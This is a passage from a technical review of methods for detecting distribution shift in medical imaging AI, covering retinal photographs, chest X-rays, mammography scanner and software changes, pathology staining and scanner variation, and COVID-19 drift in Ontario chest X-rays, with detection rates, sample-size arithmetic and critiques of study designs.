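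A clinic that records its patients' sex could detect a change from 60% to 100% women without the images. Comparing the records would detect it about 80% of the time with only 16 patients in each window. An image-based detector could still be useful because it might also find changes in attributes that nobody records. The result for sex gives some idea of how many images that could take when the attribute is hard to see.

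Missing this shift would have done little harm, at least with this model, because its sensitivity (0.66) and specificity (0.98) for referable disease were the same in men and women. The shift in image quality was far easier to detect but barely changed sensitivity, which was 0.66 on the images of lowest acceptable quality and 0.67 on excellent ones, although accuracy on the full five-grade scale fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

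### Test size, resolution and network size

Koch and colleagues looked more closely at the quality shift, with 1,000 training images throughout. The detection rates were as follows.

| Detector | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test, 50-layer network | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Classifier test, 18-layer network | 41% | 74% | 99% |
| Classifier test, small network with four convolutional layers | 8% | 6% | 18% |
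| Classifier test, 50-layer network, low resolution | 23% | 45% | 98% |
| MMD, low resolution | 12% | 15% | 42% |

The full resolution was 512 × 512 pixels and the low resolution 96 × 96. MMD ran only at low resolution because it compares every image with every other, which took too much memory at full resolution. The classifier test did worse at low resolution than at full resolution but still much better than MMD, so resolution does not explain most of the gap between them.

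More training data made up for much of the loss. When Koch and colleagues used all their training images in the 2023 version, the low-resolution classifier test detected the quality shift 99% of the time with 100 test images. The small network reached 49% with 100 test images and 100% with 500. The exception was patient sex, where the detection rate with 500 test images fell from 100% at full resolution to 66% at low resolution.

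### The same numbers in calendar time

A clinic that takes 100 retinal images a day, five days a week, would need a day and a half to collect enough unusable images to detect a broken camera. It would need 1,000 images, or two weeks, to detect a switch to images of the lowest acceptable quality or to patients with other eye diseases. Detecting a switch to Latin American patients only would take five weeks.

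Collecting the 30,500 current images for the shift in patient sex would take 305 working days, or about 14 months, and the test would still miss the shift one time in five. The 14 months would begin only once the shift was complete, and the clinic wouldn't know when that was. Any images from before the change would dilute the training sample.

A large screening programme could gather 30,500 images much faster. Rudnicka and colleagues obtained 1.2 million images from two years of screening in north-east London, and at that rate 30,500 images would take less than three weeks. But if the change affects only one clinic, pooling its images with those from all the other clinics makes the shift smaller in the combined data.

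Individual sites can be very small. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a system that had screened about 600,000 patients, using a sample from 45 sites over four and a half years. If those sites did all the screening in equal shares, each saw about 3,000 patients a year. With one image per eye, a site would need about five years to collect 30,500 images.

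The operators of the Indian system used a different kind of monitor. About once a quarter, they drew roughly 400 images at random from all users of the system and had three ophthalmologists grade each one. At the rate of severe disease in the Indian sample, 400 images would contain about 13 severe cases. The system normally recognized 97% of such cases as severe. If the operators raised an alarm whenever it failed to recognize two or more of the 13, they would have a false-alarm rate of about 6% and a 60% chance each quarter of noticing a fall in sensitivity to 85%. This monitor is crude and takes specialists' time, as Brant and colleagues acknowledge, but it measures the model's errors directly.

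### Partial shifts

In the main experiments, every current image came from the new subgroup, but in a real clinic a subgroup's share is more likely to grow by a few percentage points over several months.

Koch and colleagues tested weaker versions of the quality shift, in which images of the lowest acceptable quality were 5, 10 or 100 times as likely as the others to enter the current window. The detection rate fell as the shift became weaker, though less for the classifier test than for the other two. Even the weakest version was a big change, because it raised the share of these images from 40% in the collection to 77% in the window.

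A rise from 40% to 50% would be one sixth of the full shift. The detector would need 36 times as many test images by the inverse-square rule, or about 3,600 instead of 100, to detect the shift about 80% of the time. That assumes a network as good as the one trained on the full shift. In practice it would be worse, because five out of six current images would come from the same mix as the reference data and wouldn't help it learn the difference. The clinic with 100 images a day would need more than seven weeks to collect the test images alone.

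A partial shift can still be easy to detect if the difference is clearly visible in the images. Roschewitz and colleagues reduced the share of women in a set of chest X-rays from 51% to 25%. MMD on features from a general-purpose encoder detected the change every time with 1,000 test images, without any training on the new data. A patient's sex is much easier to recognize in a chest X-ray than in a retinal image.

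Koch and colleagues recommend testing the detectors on historical shifts from a deployed system before relying on them for live monitoring. Such a test would include partial or gradual changes, and changes nobody had thought to simulate.

### False alarms and independent images

When Koch and colleagues drew both windows from the reference data, all three detectors raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. As in the X-ray experiments, this check is easy to pass because both windows are random draws from one pool.

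The random draws also split up images of the same patient, which arrive together at a clinic. The collection holds about four images per patient, but 500 images drawn at random from the 26,150 in the test set would come from roughly 485 people. The London programme took about six images per visit, so 500 consecutive images would come from only about 85 patients.

Images from one visit share the patient's sex, ethnicity and eye diseases, and usually the camera. For detecting a change in any of these, 500 such images may provide little more information than 85 independent ones. The detection rate for the quality shift would then be closer to the 81% measured with 100 images than to the 100% measured with 500. Sampling whole visits, as Roschewitz and colleagues did with mammography exams, prevents extra false alarms, but the clinic can regain the lost sensitivity only by waiting for more patients.

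## Scanner changes in chest X-rays and mammograms

A new scanner changes how images look even if the patients stay the same, and a software update on an old scanner can do the same. Roschewitz and colleagues measured how often shift detectors detect a change of scanner, and tested the same detectors on changes in patients' sex and in how common a condition was. Like Koch and colleagues, they changed only which images entered the test window, not the images themselves.

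The study used four sets of images. PadChest contains chest X-rays from Spain, taken with two scanners, one of them made by Philips. RSNA Pneumonia also contains chest X-rays, and the monitored model is used to detect pneumonia in both sets. EMBED contains American mammograms from six scanners, and the model grades breast density in four classes. The fourth set combines three public collections of retinal photographs from the United States, India and France, which range from high-quality images to phone pictures. The reference window held 2,000 X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography exams. With 200 draws per setting, a detection rate near 25% or 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

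### Outputs for prevalence, features for scanners

Roschewitz and colleagues report these detection rates for PadChest with 1,000 test images. The feature-based detector applies MMD to the features of a network trained without labels.

| Change in PadChest | Output-based detector | Feature-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia from 4% to 20% of images | 100% | 65% |
| Women from 51% to 25% of patients | 5% | 100% |
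| Philips scanner from 42% to 25% of images | 75% | 100% |
| Average | 60% | 88% |

The rise in pneumonia makes high predicted probabilities more common, which the output-based detector picks up easily. But the model apparently gives men and women similar probabilities, so halving the share of women hardly changes the distribution of predictions. The detection rate for that shift, 5% in the table, is no better than chance.

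The feature-based detector has more trouble detecting changes in prevalence. It compares 32 numbers per image, which capture the largest differences between images, whatever causes them. Pneumonia may affect only a small part of an X-ray, and 80% of the patients still don't have it after the change.

The gap between the output-based and feature-based detectors on scanner changes was wider for mammograms. The tests reduced the most common scanner's share from 79% to 55% or 33%. With 250 exams, the output-based detector caught 25% of these shifts, while the feature-based detector caught at least 80% with every encoder except an untrained one.

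As with patients' sex, a clinic could instead compare its scanner records. With only 60 exams in each window, this comparison would detect a fall from 79% to 55% about 80% of the time. But Roschewitz and colleagues point out that such records can't reveal a prevalence shift.

### The choice of encoder

MMD can only find differences that the encoder preserves. The team compared an untrained network, a network trained to label everyday photographs, the diagnostic model's own encoder, and two self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels. The self-supervised method, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to match them among copies of many other images. The network therefore has to keep whatever distinguishes one image from another, which can include the patient's sex and the scanner, while a network trained only to recognize pneumonia can discard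 both.

On the chest X-rays, the self-supervised encoders detected an average of 85% of the sex shifts with 250 test images and 100% with 1,000. Both encoders trained with labels missed a drop in the share of women from 44% to 25% in the RSNA set, even with large test windows. A self-supervised encoder trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than one trained on the same type of medical image, so a hospital could download a general-purpose encoder instead of training its own.

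A reviewer for MICCAI 2025, where the study appeared, asked whether these encoders might fail to record some attributes. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the self-supervised encoders had beaten the others on every covariate shift they tested. That is good evidence that the encoders record sex and scanner, but not that they record attributes nobody tested. SimCLR also trains a network to ignore certain image alterations, usually including cropping and changes in color or contrast. A scanner change that resembles one of these might be harder to detect.

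The encoder is also the most likely reason MMD did well here but poorly in the retinal study by Koch and colleagues. They trained a new kernel for each shift, on images of only 96 × 96 pixels, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues used a fixed kernel on the features of a ready-made encoder. The encoder alone can make a difference this large, since the same test on the same RSNA X-rays failed with one encoder and detected the shift reliably with another.

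However, neither team ran both versions of MMD on the same shift. The later study's retinal shifts were between collections from different countries and cameras, and such shifts are probably much easier to detect than a change in patients' sex. Koch and colleagues needed 30,000 training images per side to detect the retinal sex shift, and it is unknown whether a self-supervised encoder could detect it.

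### Combining the two detectors

A hospital can't know in advance which kind of shift it will face, so Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two detectors. The combined detector runs a KS test on each of the model's outputs and one MMD test on the features, then applies a Bonferroni correction across all the tests. With 1,000 images, its average detection rate on the three PadChest shifts was close to 100%. Across all the datasets, it exceeded 80% for nearly every shift.

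The correction has a drawback. One reviewer noted that the better single detector sometimes beat the combination, and the team replied that it claimed only the best average. The average seems more useful for a monitor that has to handle unknown shifts, although it depends on which shifts the researchers included.

After an alarm, a second procedure tries to identify what changed. It estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the reference images to match, and repeats the tests. If the features no longer differ, the procedure attributes the alarm to prevalence alone. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the procedure also reports a prevalence shift if resampling removed a difference in the outputs. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified pure prevalence shifts 95% of the time and mixed shifts 85% of the time.

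If a new scanner raises all the model's scores, this procedure could report a mixed shift when only the scanner has changed. The prevalence estimate relies on sick and healthy patients scoring the same as before, so higher scores would raise the estimate even if no more patients were ill.

### Four images from one exam

Each EMBED exam consists of four images, two of each breast, so a woman with dense breasts adds four similar images to the same window. MMD gets its p-value by randomly relabelling the data from the two windows. If the relabelling moved single images, it would often split a woman's images between the two groups. The groups would then have many women in common and look more alike than two windows of different women would. The MMD of the original windows would seem unusually large by comparison, and the detector would raise false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this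 by moving whole exams.

The standard KS test has no relabelling step to adjust in this way. If all four images in each exam received identical predictions, a KS test set to a 5% false alarm rate would actually raise false alarms about 75% of the time. A test that compares averages, at the same setting, would raise them 33% of the time.

On EMBED, the output-based and combined detectors raised somewhat more false alarms than they should have. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to the unequal class sizes, which they say let small samples differ by chance. This explanation is doubtful, because the KS test already allows for chance differences, whatever the class sizes. Correlation between images of the same exam is a more plausible cause, since the team describes exam-level relabelling only for MMD. But strong correlation would have produced far more false alarms than the team reports.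 There may also have been a small real difference between the two parts of the dataset that supplied the reference and test windows. A clinic can remove the correlation within exams by averaging each exam's four predictions and testing the averages.

### What resampling leaves out

As in the other resampling experiments, the windows have no order in time, and the scanner mix changes abruptly. The experiments therefore measure the detection rate per window, but not how long detection takes.

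A real scanner replacement begins on a particular date, often in one room, and the old and new scanners may run side by side for months. The two scanners may also be used for different patients. If a hospital uses one mainly for emergencies, for example, changing the scanner mix also changes the patient mix, and a detector may be responding to either change.

### Scanner and software changes in breast screening

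Four mammography units of the same model, used for breast screening in north-east Scotland, received a software upgrade at different times. A commercial AI system later analyzed the stored images from 2016 to 2019. With one fixed threshold, it would have recalled 8% to 13% of women for further tests in the months before the upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards. The AI system had not changed, and the human readers' recall rate stayed in roughly the same range. After seeing the jump in recalls, the investigators checked the image headers, which recorded the new software version. Setting a separate threshold for each software version brought the AI system's overall recall rate to 13%.

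Nobody ran a shift detector, but one could have monitored the share of women the model recalled, which requires no labels. Suppose it tested each unit's recall rate at the 5% significance level against a well-established baseline of 13%, the highest monthly rate before the upgrade. It would have needed about 90 exams to detect, with 80% probability, a rise to 24%, the lowest monthly rate after the upgrade. This estimate is cautious because using these months gives the smallest rise. The busier units handled roughly 20 women per working day, so the alarm there would probably have come within a week.

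Pooling the units would have delayed the alarm. If one of four equally busy units changes, the pooled recall rate shifts only a quarter as much as that unit's own rate. Detecting the smaller shift takes about 16 times as many exams, and pooled exams arrive only four times as fast, so the alarm takes about four times as long. Monitoring each unit separately is faster, but each monitor adds false alarms.

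*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that monitored the recall rate during live use. The team ran Google's mammography model at 12 London screening sites from late November 2023, without letting it influence decisions. They had set its thresholds on images from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team adjusted the thresholds, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The target was a gap of at most two percentage points, but the second service's rate was still more than five points above the human reader's 4.7%.

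A formal test could have detected the rise in recalls sooner than the two-week review. The model had recalled 6.5% of women in an earlier evaluation on stored images. Detecting a rise from 6.5% to 12% takes about 190 exams, which either service completes in less than a week.

The cause would have been harder to establish. Newer scanners probably contributed, because in the stored images the model recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic scanner and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the human readers' behavior and in the mix of cases. They found that the recall rate varied widely from week to week, so a simple test on it would be prone to false alarms.

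A different scanner can also make a model flag too few women. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a commercial system with a single threshold to 22,673 Swiss mammograms. The system flagged 23.5% of exams from a Siemens scanner but 5.0% from a Philips one. On the Philips scanner, 12 of the 33 cancers found in screening fell below the threshold, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens. According to the vendor, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners.

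Blum and colleagues compared different scanners rather than one site before and after a replacement, and they did not try a shift detector. If a site switched from the Siemens to the Philips scanner, a test on the share of flagged exams would need about 30 exams to detect the change 80% of the time. Without a monitor, staff might take longer to notice this fault than the Scottish one, because this one reduces their workload.

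A model's performance can also depend on how staff operate a scanner. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) analyzed 28,278 mammograms and found that the specificity of a combination of AI models was 4.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure. Exposure had no clear effect on radiologists, so, as in Scotland, the people reading the images might have no reason to suspect a problem.

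In these screening programmes, the model's outputs changed a lot with the scanner or its software, whereas in EMBED they barely changed. One likely reason is that the EMBED model was trained on images from the same group of scanners, so a new mix of them made little difference to its predictions. The Scottish and Swiss systems were used on images from equipment that was rare or absent in their training data. A feature-based detector might raise an alarm in both situations, but the hospital would urgently need a new threshold only in the second.

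Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tried to correct for such changes by adjusting the scores from a new scanner until their distribution matches the reference distribution. For example, the highest-scoring 5% of exams on the new scanner receive the scores of the highest 5% on the old one. On a scanner made by IMS Giotto, the adjustment raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from 1.30 to 1.65. On Siemens and GE scanners, it left the sum almost unchanged but restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

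The team also simulated a software update by sharpening the images at an imaginary site with 250 exams a week. The method calculated each correction from the previous two weeks of exams, so the first week after the update went uncorrected, and the correction didn't rely entirely on new images until the third week. The simulation measured how well the correction worked but did not measure how soon an alarm would have sounded.

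The correction assumes that the prevalence of cancer stays about the same. If cancer became more common, the method would lower women's scores to fit the old distribution and could hide the increase. The team suggests waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that someone can look for other causes.

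## Staining and scanner differences between pathology laboratories

Pathology laboratories stain tissue before scanning it, so images from two hospitals can differ because of the staining, the scanner, or both.

### How a slide gets its color

Thin slices of tissue are nearly transparent, so technicians stain them. They cut a slice about 5 micrometers thick from tissue embedded in wax, dissolve the wax, and bathe the slice in hematoxylin, which colors cell nuclei blue-purple, and then in eosin, which colors most of the rest pink. Longer baths give stronger color. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* lists other causes of variation: solutions degrade with storage and temperature, slices vary in thickness, and pathologists prefer different color balances.

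Scanners add further differences. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, attribute these to optics, which affect sharpness, light sources, which affect contrast, and the manufacturers' compression software. A change of scanner can therefore alter fine texture as well as color.

Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, measured how much staining and scanning each contribute to color variation, using tissue that other researchers had stained in 13 ways and digitized on seven slide scanners. Hematoxylin strength varied somewhat more between staining methods than between scanners (standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.47). The color contrast between hematoxylin and eosin, measured as an angle, depended mainly on the scanner (3.7 degrees for the scanner and 1.9 for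 the staining method).

### How Camelyon17 became a standard shift

Camelyon17 began as a contest to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes the slides, which came from five Dutch centers. Slides from three centers were scanned on the same 3DHistech machine, those from the fourth on a Hamamatsu scanner, and those from the fifth on a Philips. The contest was not about distribution shift, and its training and test sets both contained slides from all five centers.

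*WILDS* turned it into a shift benchmark. Pathologists had outlined the tumors on only 50 of the slides, ten per hospital, and *WILDS* cut these into about 450,000 small patches, half of which contain tumor. Three hospitals supply the training data, and the fifth is the test set because its patches looked the most distinctive. A standard classifier was right on 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth. Adding a single slide from the fifth hospital to the training data raised accuracy on its other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the shift explains much of the loss.

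The shift is real in that nobody altered the images, but it is not typical. *WILDS* includes only datasets on which standard models lose a lot of performance. One hospital's images also rarely change overnight to look like another's. The closest everyday equivalents are installing a new scanner and moving the staining to a central laboratory.

### Two alarms, one failure

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, used these patches to test whether the size of a shift predicts a loss of performance. Their model, PathGen-CLIP, was trained on 1.6 million pathology images with captions, none of them from Camelyon17. It classifies a patch as tumor or normal according to which of two text descriptions fits the image better.

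The reference data were 33,560 patches from the three training hospitals. From each new hospital, the team drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches and measured how far the model's image features had moved from the reference. They used MMD, the Wasserstein distance (the average distance cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other) and the Mahalanobis distance, which scales differences by the normal spread of the data. They divided each result by a baseline, the average distance between the full reference set and batches of 5,000 drawn from it.

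| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 times baseline | about 25 times baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times baseline | about 270 times baseline |
| Change in PathGen-CLIP's AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Accuracy of the *WILDS* classifier | 84.9% | 70.3% |

A classifier two-sample test also easily separated both hospitals' data from the reference data. Every method detected both shifts, but the model's performance dropped at only one hospital, the one with the smaller shift by Mahalanobis distance.

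The last row shows that the harm also depends on the model. The *WILDS* classifier did worst at the fifth hospital, where PathGen-CLIP improved. A distance computed from the images alone would be the same for both models, so it could not rank the two hospitals correctly for both models.

Guan and Zhou propose also monitoring the model's confidence, measured as the average distance of its tumor probabilities from 50%, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1. Confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the fourth hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the fifth, and AUC changed in the same direction at each. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an indicator unrelated to performance would match the direction of AUC at both hospitals one time in four. The 20 batches add little evidence, since all of a hospital's batches came from the same ten slides. Guan and Zhou also kept every batch at half tumor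 and half normal. In routine use the mix varies, and if a model is more confident about normal tissue than about tumors, a change in the mix would change average confidence even if the model performed as well as before.

### Five thousand patches, 163 measurements

Patches from one slide share a patient, a staining run and a scan. In *WILDS* many also overlap, and direct neighbors can have two-thirds of their area in common. If a window contains n patches, with m from each slide, and any two patches from the same slide have a correlation of ρ, the window carries as much information about an average as this number of independent patches:

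effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 5,000 patches come from 50 slides, 100 per slide, and the correlation ρ between patches from the same slide is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7 and the effective number of patches is 163. Taking ten times as many patches from the same slides would raise the effective number only to 166. With 5,000 patches from 500 slides, ten per slide, it would be about 1,350.

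A test that treats the 5,000 patches as independent underestimates the noise by a factor of √30.7, or about 5.5. A comparison of averages with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would then raise a false alarm about 72% of the time. Testing slide averages avoids this, as with mammography exams, but the smallest shift the test can reliably detect is then about 5.5 times as large as it would be with 5,000 independent patches.

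The same problem affects the baseline in Guan and Zhou's experiment. Their baseline batches came from the same 30 slides as the reference set, so they left out the normal variation between slides. If the 5,000 patches had come from ten new slides at the reference hospitals, with the same laboratory and scanner, the average of a feature would typically differ from the reference by about 14 times as much as in the baseline, assuming a correlation of 0.3, or about eight times as much with a correlation of 0.1. The hospitals almost certainly differ, but "25 times baseline" greatly exaggerates how unusual they are.

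The classifier two-sample test has a similar weakness. Carloni and colleagues note that pathology encoders can record which slide a patch came from. If the classifier trains on some patches of a slide and is tested on others, it can tell the two sets of slides apart by recognizing individual slides, so the test might report a shift even when both sets come from one hospital.

### What is left to measure when every detector fires

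Detection rates on Camelyon17 separate good detectors from bad ones when windows are small, but not when they contain 5,000 patches. At 50 patches, the detection rates of the detectors that Ginsberg and colleagues compared ranged from 13% to 100%. Those 50 patches were drawn at random from ten slides, whereas the first 50 that a laboratory collected would all come from one slide and carry much less information. If patches from the same slide have a correlation of 0.3, the ten-slide sample is equivalent to about 23 independent patches and the one-slide sample to about 3. It would be more useful to report how many slides a detector needs than how many patches.

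The dataset could also support a realistic check of false alarms. A shift detector doesn't need tumor outlines, so it could use all 1,000 slides of Camelyon17, 200 per hospital, instead of the 50 with outlines. Comparing two separate groups of 50 slides from the same hospital would include the variation between slides that random patches hide. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (2026), a study of tumor detection, already uses 492 slides from the larger collection and treats groups of about five slides, rather than patches, as its statistical unit.

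With only five hospitals, it is harder to establish whether a detector can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Some newer methods are designed to make this distinction, including the one in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, which was also tested on Camelyon17. But two unfamiliar hospitals provide only two examples of a shift, however many patches they supply. The causes of a shift are also hard to separate, because only one hospital used the Hamamatsu scanner and only one used the Philips. Guan and Zhou assign the Hamamatsu to the fourth hospital and the Philips to the fifth, but *WILDS* defines its split by hospital, not by scanner.

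### How much stain and scanner change a prediction

Scanning the same glass slide on several machines removes the differences in patients and staining. Carloni and colleagues did this with 323 lung cancer specimens and six scanners. They tested five foundation models, which are large encoders trained on many pathology images. Each had a small classifier on top that predicted whether the tumor had an EGFR mutation. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the model's raw score across scanners by the size of its average. The mean ratio ranged from 0.32 to 0.45.

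At the lower figure, a specimen's average score of −2 corresponds to a 12% chance of a mutation, and one standard deviation either way gives 7% or 21%. The ratio can exaggerate the problem, though, because it becomes very large when a specimen's average score is close to zero.

In two-dimensional plots of the features, the slides clustered by scanner for four of the five encoders. The fifth, UNI, showed no visible clustering by scanner, but its predictions varied as much as those of the others, with a ratio of 0.40. Predictions can therefore be unstable even when such a plot shows no shift.

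A change of scanner affects models much more on some tasks than on others. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) found that models for spotting dividing cells had an F1 score of 0.683 on images from the scanner they had trained on and 0.325 when they had trained on a different one. F1 combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. A measure of the distance between scanners, based on how well a classifier can tell their images apart, did not reflect this loss. By contrast, in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three models gave most slides the same cancer grade on all three scanners tested, and most disagreements were by a single grade.

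One reason a shift can be obvious but fairly harmless is that it may move all patches in the same direction. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) found that one encoder's features kept a similar shape from scanner to scanner, which suggests a nearly constant offset. Suppose a scanner adds the same vector d to the features x of every patch, and the model's score is a weighted sum, w·x + b. Each score then becomes

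w·x + b + w·d

If a new stain or scanner adds the same offset d to every patch's features, a linear model with weights w changes every score by w·d. A test on the average features detects the offset easily, but the model ranks patches exactly as before, so its AUC is unchanged. The loss of AUC at the fourth Camelyon17 hospital must therefore have involved more than a constant offset. Even when AUC is unchanged, the number of cases above a fixed threshold can change a lot, as it did after the Scottish mammography upgrade. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study in which a change of scanner left AUC largely stable but shifted the predicted probabilities.

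To isolate the effect of staining, Schoenpflug and colleagues changed the stain digitally. They converted each pixel's brightness into optical density, a measure of how much light the tissue absorbs, and split it into hematoxylin and eosin components. This let them strengthen, weaken or recolor each stain without altering the tissue. They applied four such changes to slides from 738 patients and ran 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some colorectal cancers.

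AUC varied by 0.007 between the best and worst staining conditions for the steadiest model, and by 0.079 for the least steady. The median model lost at most 0.006 in any condition. The largest loss, 0.078, came from making the two stains more similar in color. Models with a higher AUC on the original slides were only slightly steadier, so a laboratory can't infer a model's robustness from its accuracy.

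These results probably understate the effect on a working laboratory. AUC does not change when all scores rise or fall together, and Schoenpflug and colleagues leave the stability of the scores themselves to future work. Each simulated condition also gave all slides the same stain strength or stain colors, which removed some of the usual variation between slides. That may be why 127 of the 306 models performed best under strong staining.

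### New reagents and aging scanners

The changes a monitor would encounter most often, such as a fresh batch of stain, are smaller than a change of hospital. Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, measured such changes in a working laboratory, using slides carrying a stain-absorbing film. Three staining machines of the same model ran the same protocol. Within one run, stain strength on each machine varied by 6% to 9% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). Over five days, with five runs a day, it varied by 23% to 30%. The team thinks diluted reagents and the large number of slides processed were the likely causes.

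By these figures, 85% to 95% of the variance in stain strength lay between runs. A rack of 30 slides from one run would therefore provide little more information about a laboratory's usual stain strength than a single slide. Comparing slide averages instead of patches would not be enough to prevent false alarms, because slides from the same run are not independent either. The correlation would be lower in real tissue, because tissue is less sensitive to stain than the film and slides also differ in thickness and cell content.

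If the film's stain strength varied independently by 27% between runs, a monitor would need an estimated 18 runs in each window, or four days at five runs a day, to detect a lasting 25% change 80% of the time. Detecting a 10% change would take about 114 runs, or more than four weeks. Dunn and colleagues did not record when staff replaced the reagents, so their data can't be used to estimate how much a new batch changes stain strength.

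Staining the same tissue every time would remove differences between patients. Laurinaviciene, Plancoulaine and colleagues built such a system for a different stain, using consecutive slices from one block of ten breast cancer samples (*Digital immunohistochemistry platform for the staining variation monitoring*, 2014). But a control block runs out after a few hundred slices, as Dunn and colleagues point out, and the next block may look different, which could set off the alarm.

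None of these studies followed a scanner as it aged. Dunn and colleagues expected their scanner's color measurements to vary by only 0.47%, far less than the stain, but that figure does not cover years of wear. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that repeated scans of one slide measure the scanner's contribution directly. A laboratory could rescan a few reference slides every month and compare the model's scores. This would rule out new patients and new stain batches as causes of any change, but the laboratory would have to allow for the slides' stain fading over the years.

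## COVID-19 in the chest X-rays of one Ontario hospital system

The imaging experiments described so far sampled their windows without regard to dates, so they could not measure how late an alarm was. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, ran shift detectors on several years of chest X-rays in calendar order. The period includes March 2020, when COVID-19 began to change which patients came to hospital and what their lungs looked like.

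The images came from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The team used 239,235 X-rays from 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. This excludes side views, images with incomplete records and images from rarely used machines. The monitored model estimates the probability of each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The team had fine-tuned it on 10,000 X-rays from the first half of 2016.

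All three detectors used MMD. The feature-based detector compared 512 numbers per image from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The output-based detector compared the model's 14 probabilities. The third joined both sets of numbers and ran a single test, whereas the combined detector of Roschewitz and colleagues ran separate tests with a Bonferroni correction.

The team also tracked the model's AUC, averaged over the findings. Calculating AUC requires labels, which software extracted from the radiologists' reports. In *Trillium Health Partners Adult Posteroanterior Chest Radiograph External Test Set (2016–2020)*, Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) checked the same software against 502 hand-labeled reports from a related set of Trillium X-rays and found it 94% accurate.

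### How the rolling windows add delay

For each test, Kore and colleagues drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from an earlier 30-day period, with 30 days between the two. They then moved both periods forward in time for the next test.

Suppose all the images change on a single day. After 15 days, half of the test window comes from after the change, and after 30 days all of it does. After 60 days, changed images start to enter the reference window. After 90 days, both windows contain only changed images, so the alarm stops even if the change is permanent. If the detector needs a half-changed test window, it raises the alarm on day 15 at the earliest. If it also runs only once every 30 days, the alarm comes on day 30 on average. An epidemic takes longer to detect because cases build up gradually.

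Trillium could have used shorter windows. The dataset averages 131 images a day, so the 500 images the detector used from each 30-day period would arrive in about four days. But a four-day window would contain more repeat X-rays of the same inpatients, and so less independent information. Trillium could also have kept the 30-day periods and used all of the roughly 4,000 images in each. By the square-root rule, the detector could then have found shifts about a third as large.

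When a period held fewer than 500 images, the team lengthened it until it reached 500. The rule allows for the fall in other hospital visits at the start of the pandemic, but it slows the monitor just when the patients are changing. At Trillium's average volume, the rule would apply only if the number of X-rays fell by nearly nine-tenths, so it may seldom have been used there. At a hospital with 20 X-rays a day, a fall of one-sixth would trigger it.

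### A late alarm and a steady AUC

The combined detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay, while the AUC barely changed. Kore and colleagues do not give the delay in days.

The alarm at the end of the wave is a side effect of the rolling reference window. By then the reference images came from the pandemic, so a return towards normal counted as a shift. With a fixed reference window from before the pandemic, the same return would have ended the alarm.

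The AUC may have stayed steady for several reasons. COVID-19 pneumonia typically appears as hazy patches in both lungs, which a model can recognize as one of its existing findings without knowing the cause. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so accuracy measured on those findings could not reveal that the model lacked a category for it. Averaging also hides changes. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for individual findings changed more, though they found the individual scores very noisy. The software that extracts the labels may also make different mistakes when radiologists start describing a new disease.

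Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the data have shifted. But a hospital mainly wants to know whether the model still works, and this shift was harmless as measured by AUC. The alarm would still have been a useful prompt to ask whether a model without a COVID-19 category was adequate for the new patients.

It is hard to say how much an alarm from this monitor would have meant to a hospital that didn't already know about COVID-19. The team did not correct the p-values for repeated testing, and plotted them over time without counting the alarms before March 2020. One test a month from January 2017 to February 2020 would produce about two false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 86%. The two windows always come from different times of year, so an ordinary influenza season could also set off the detector.

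### How many COVID-19 cases a window must contain

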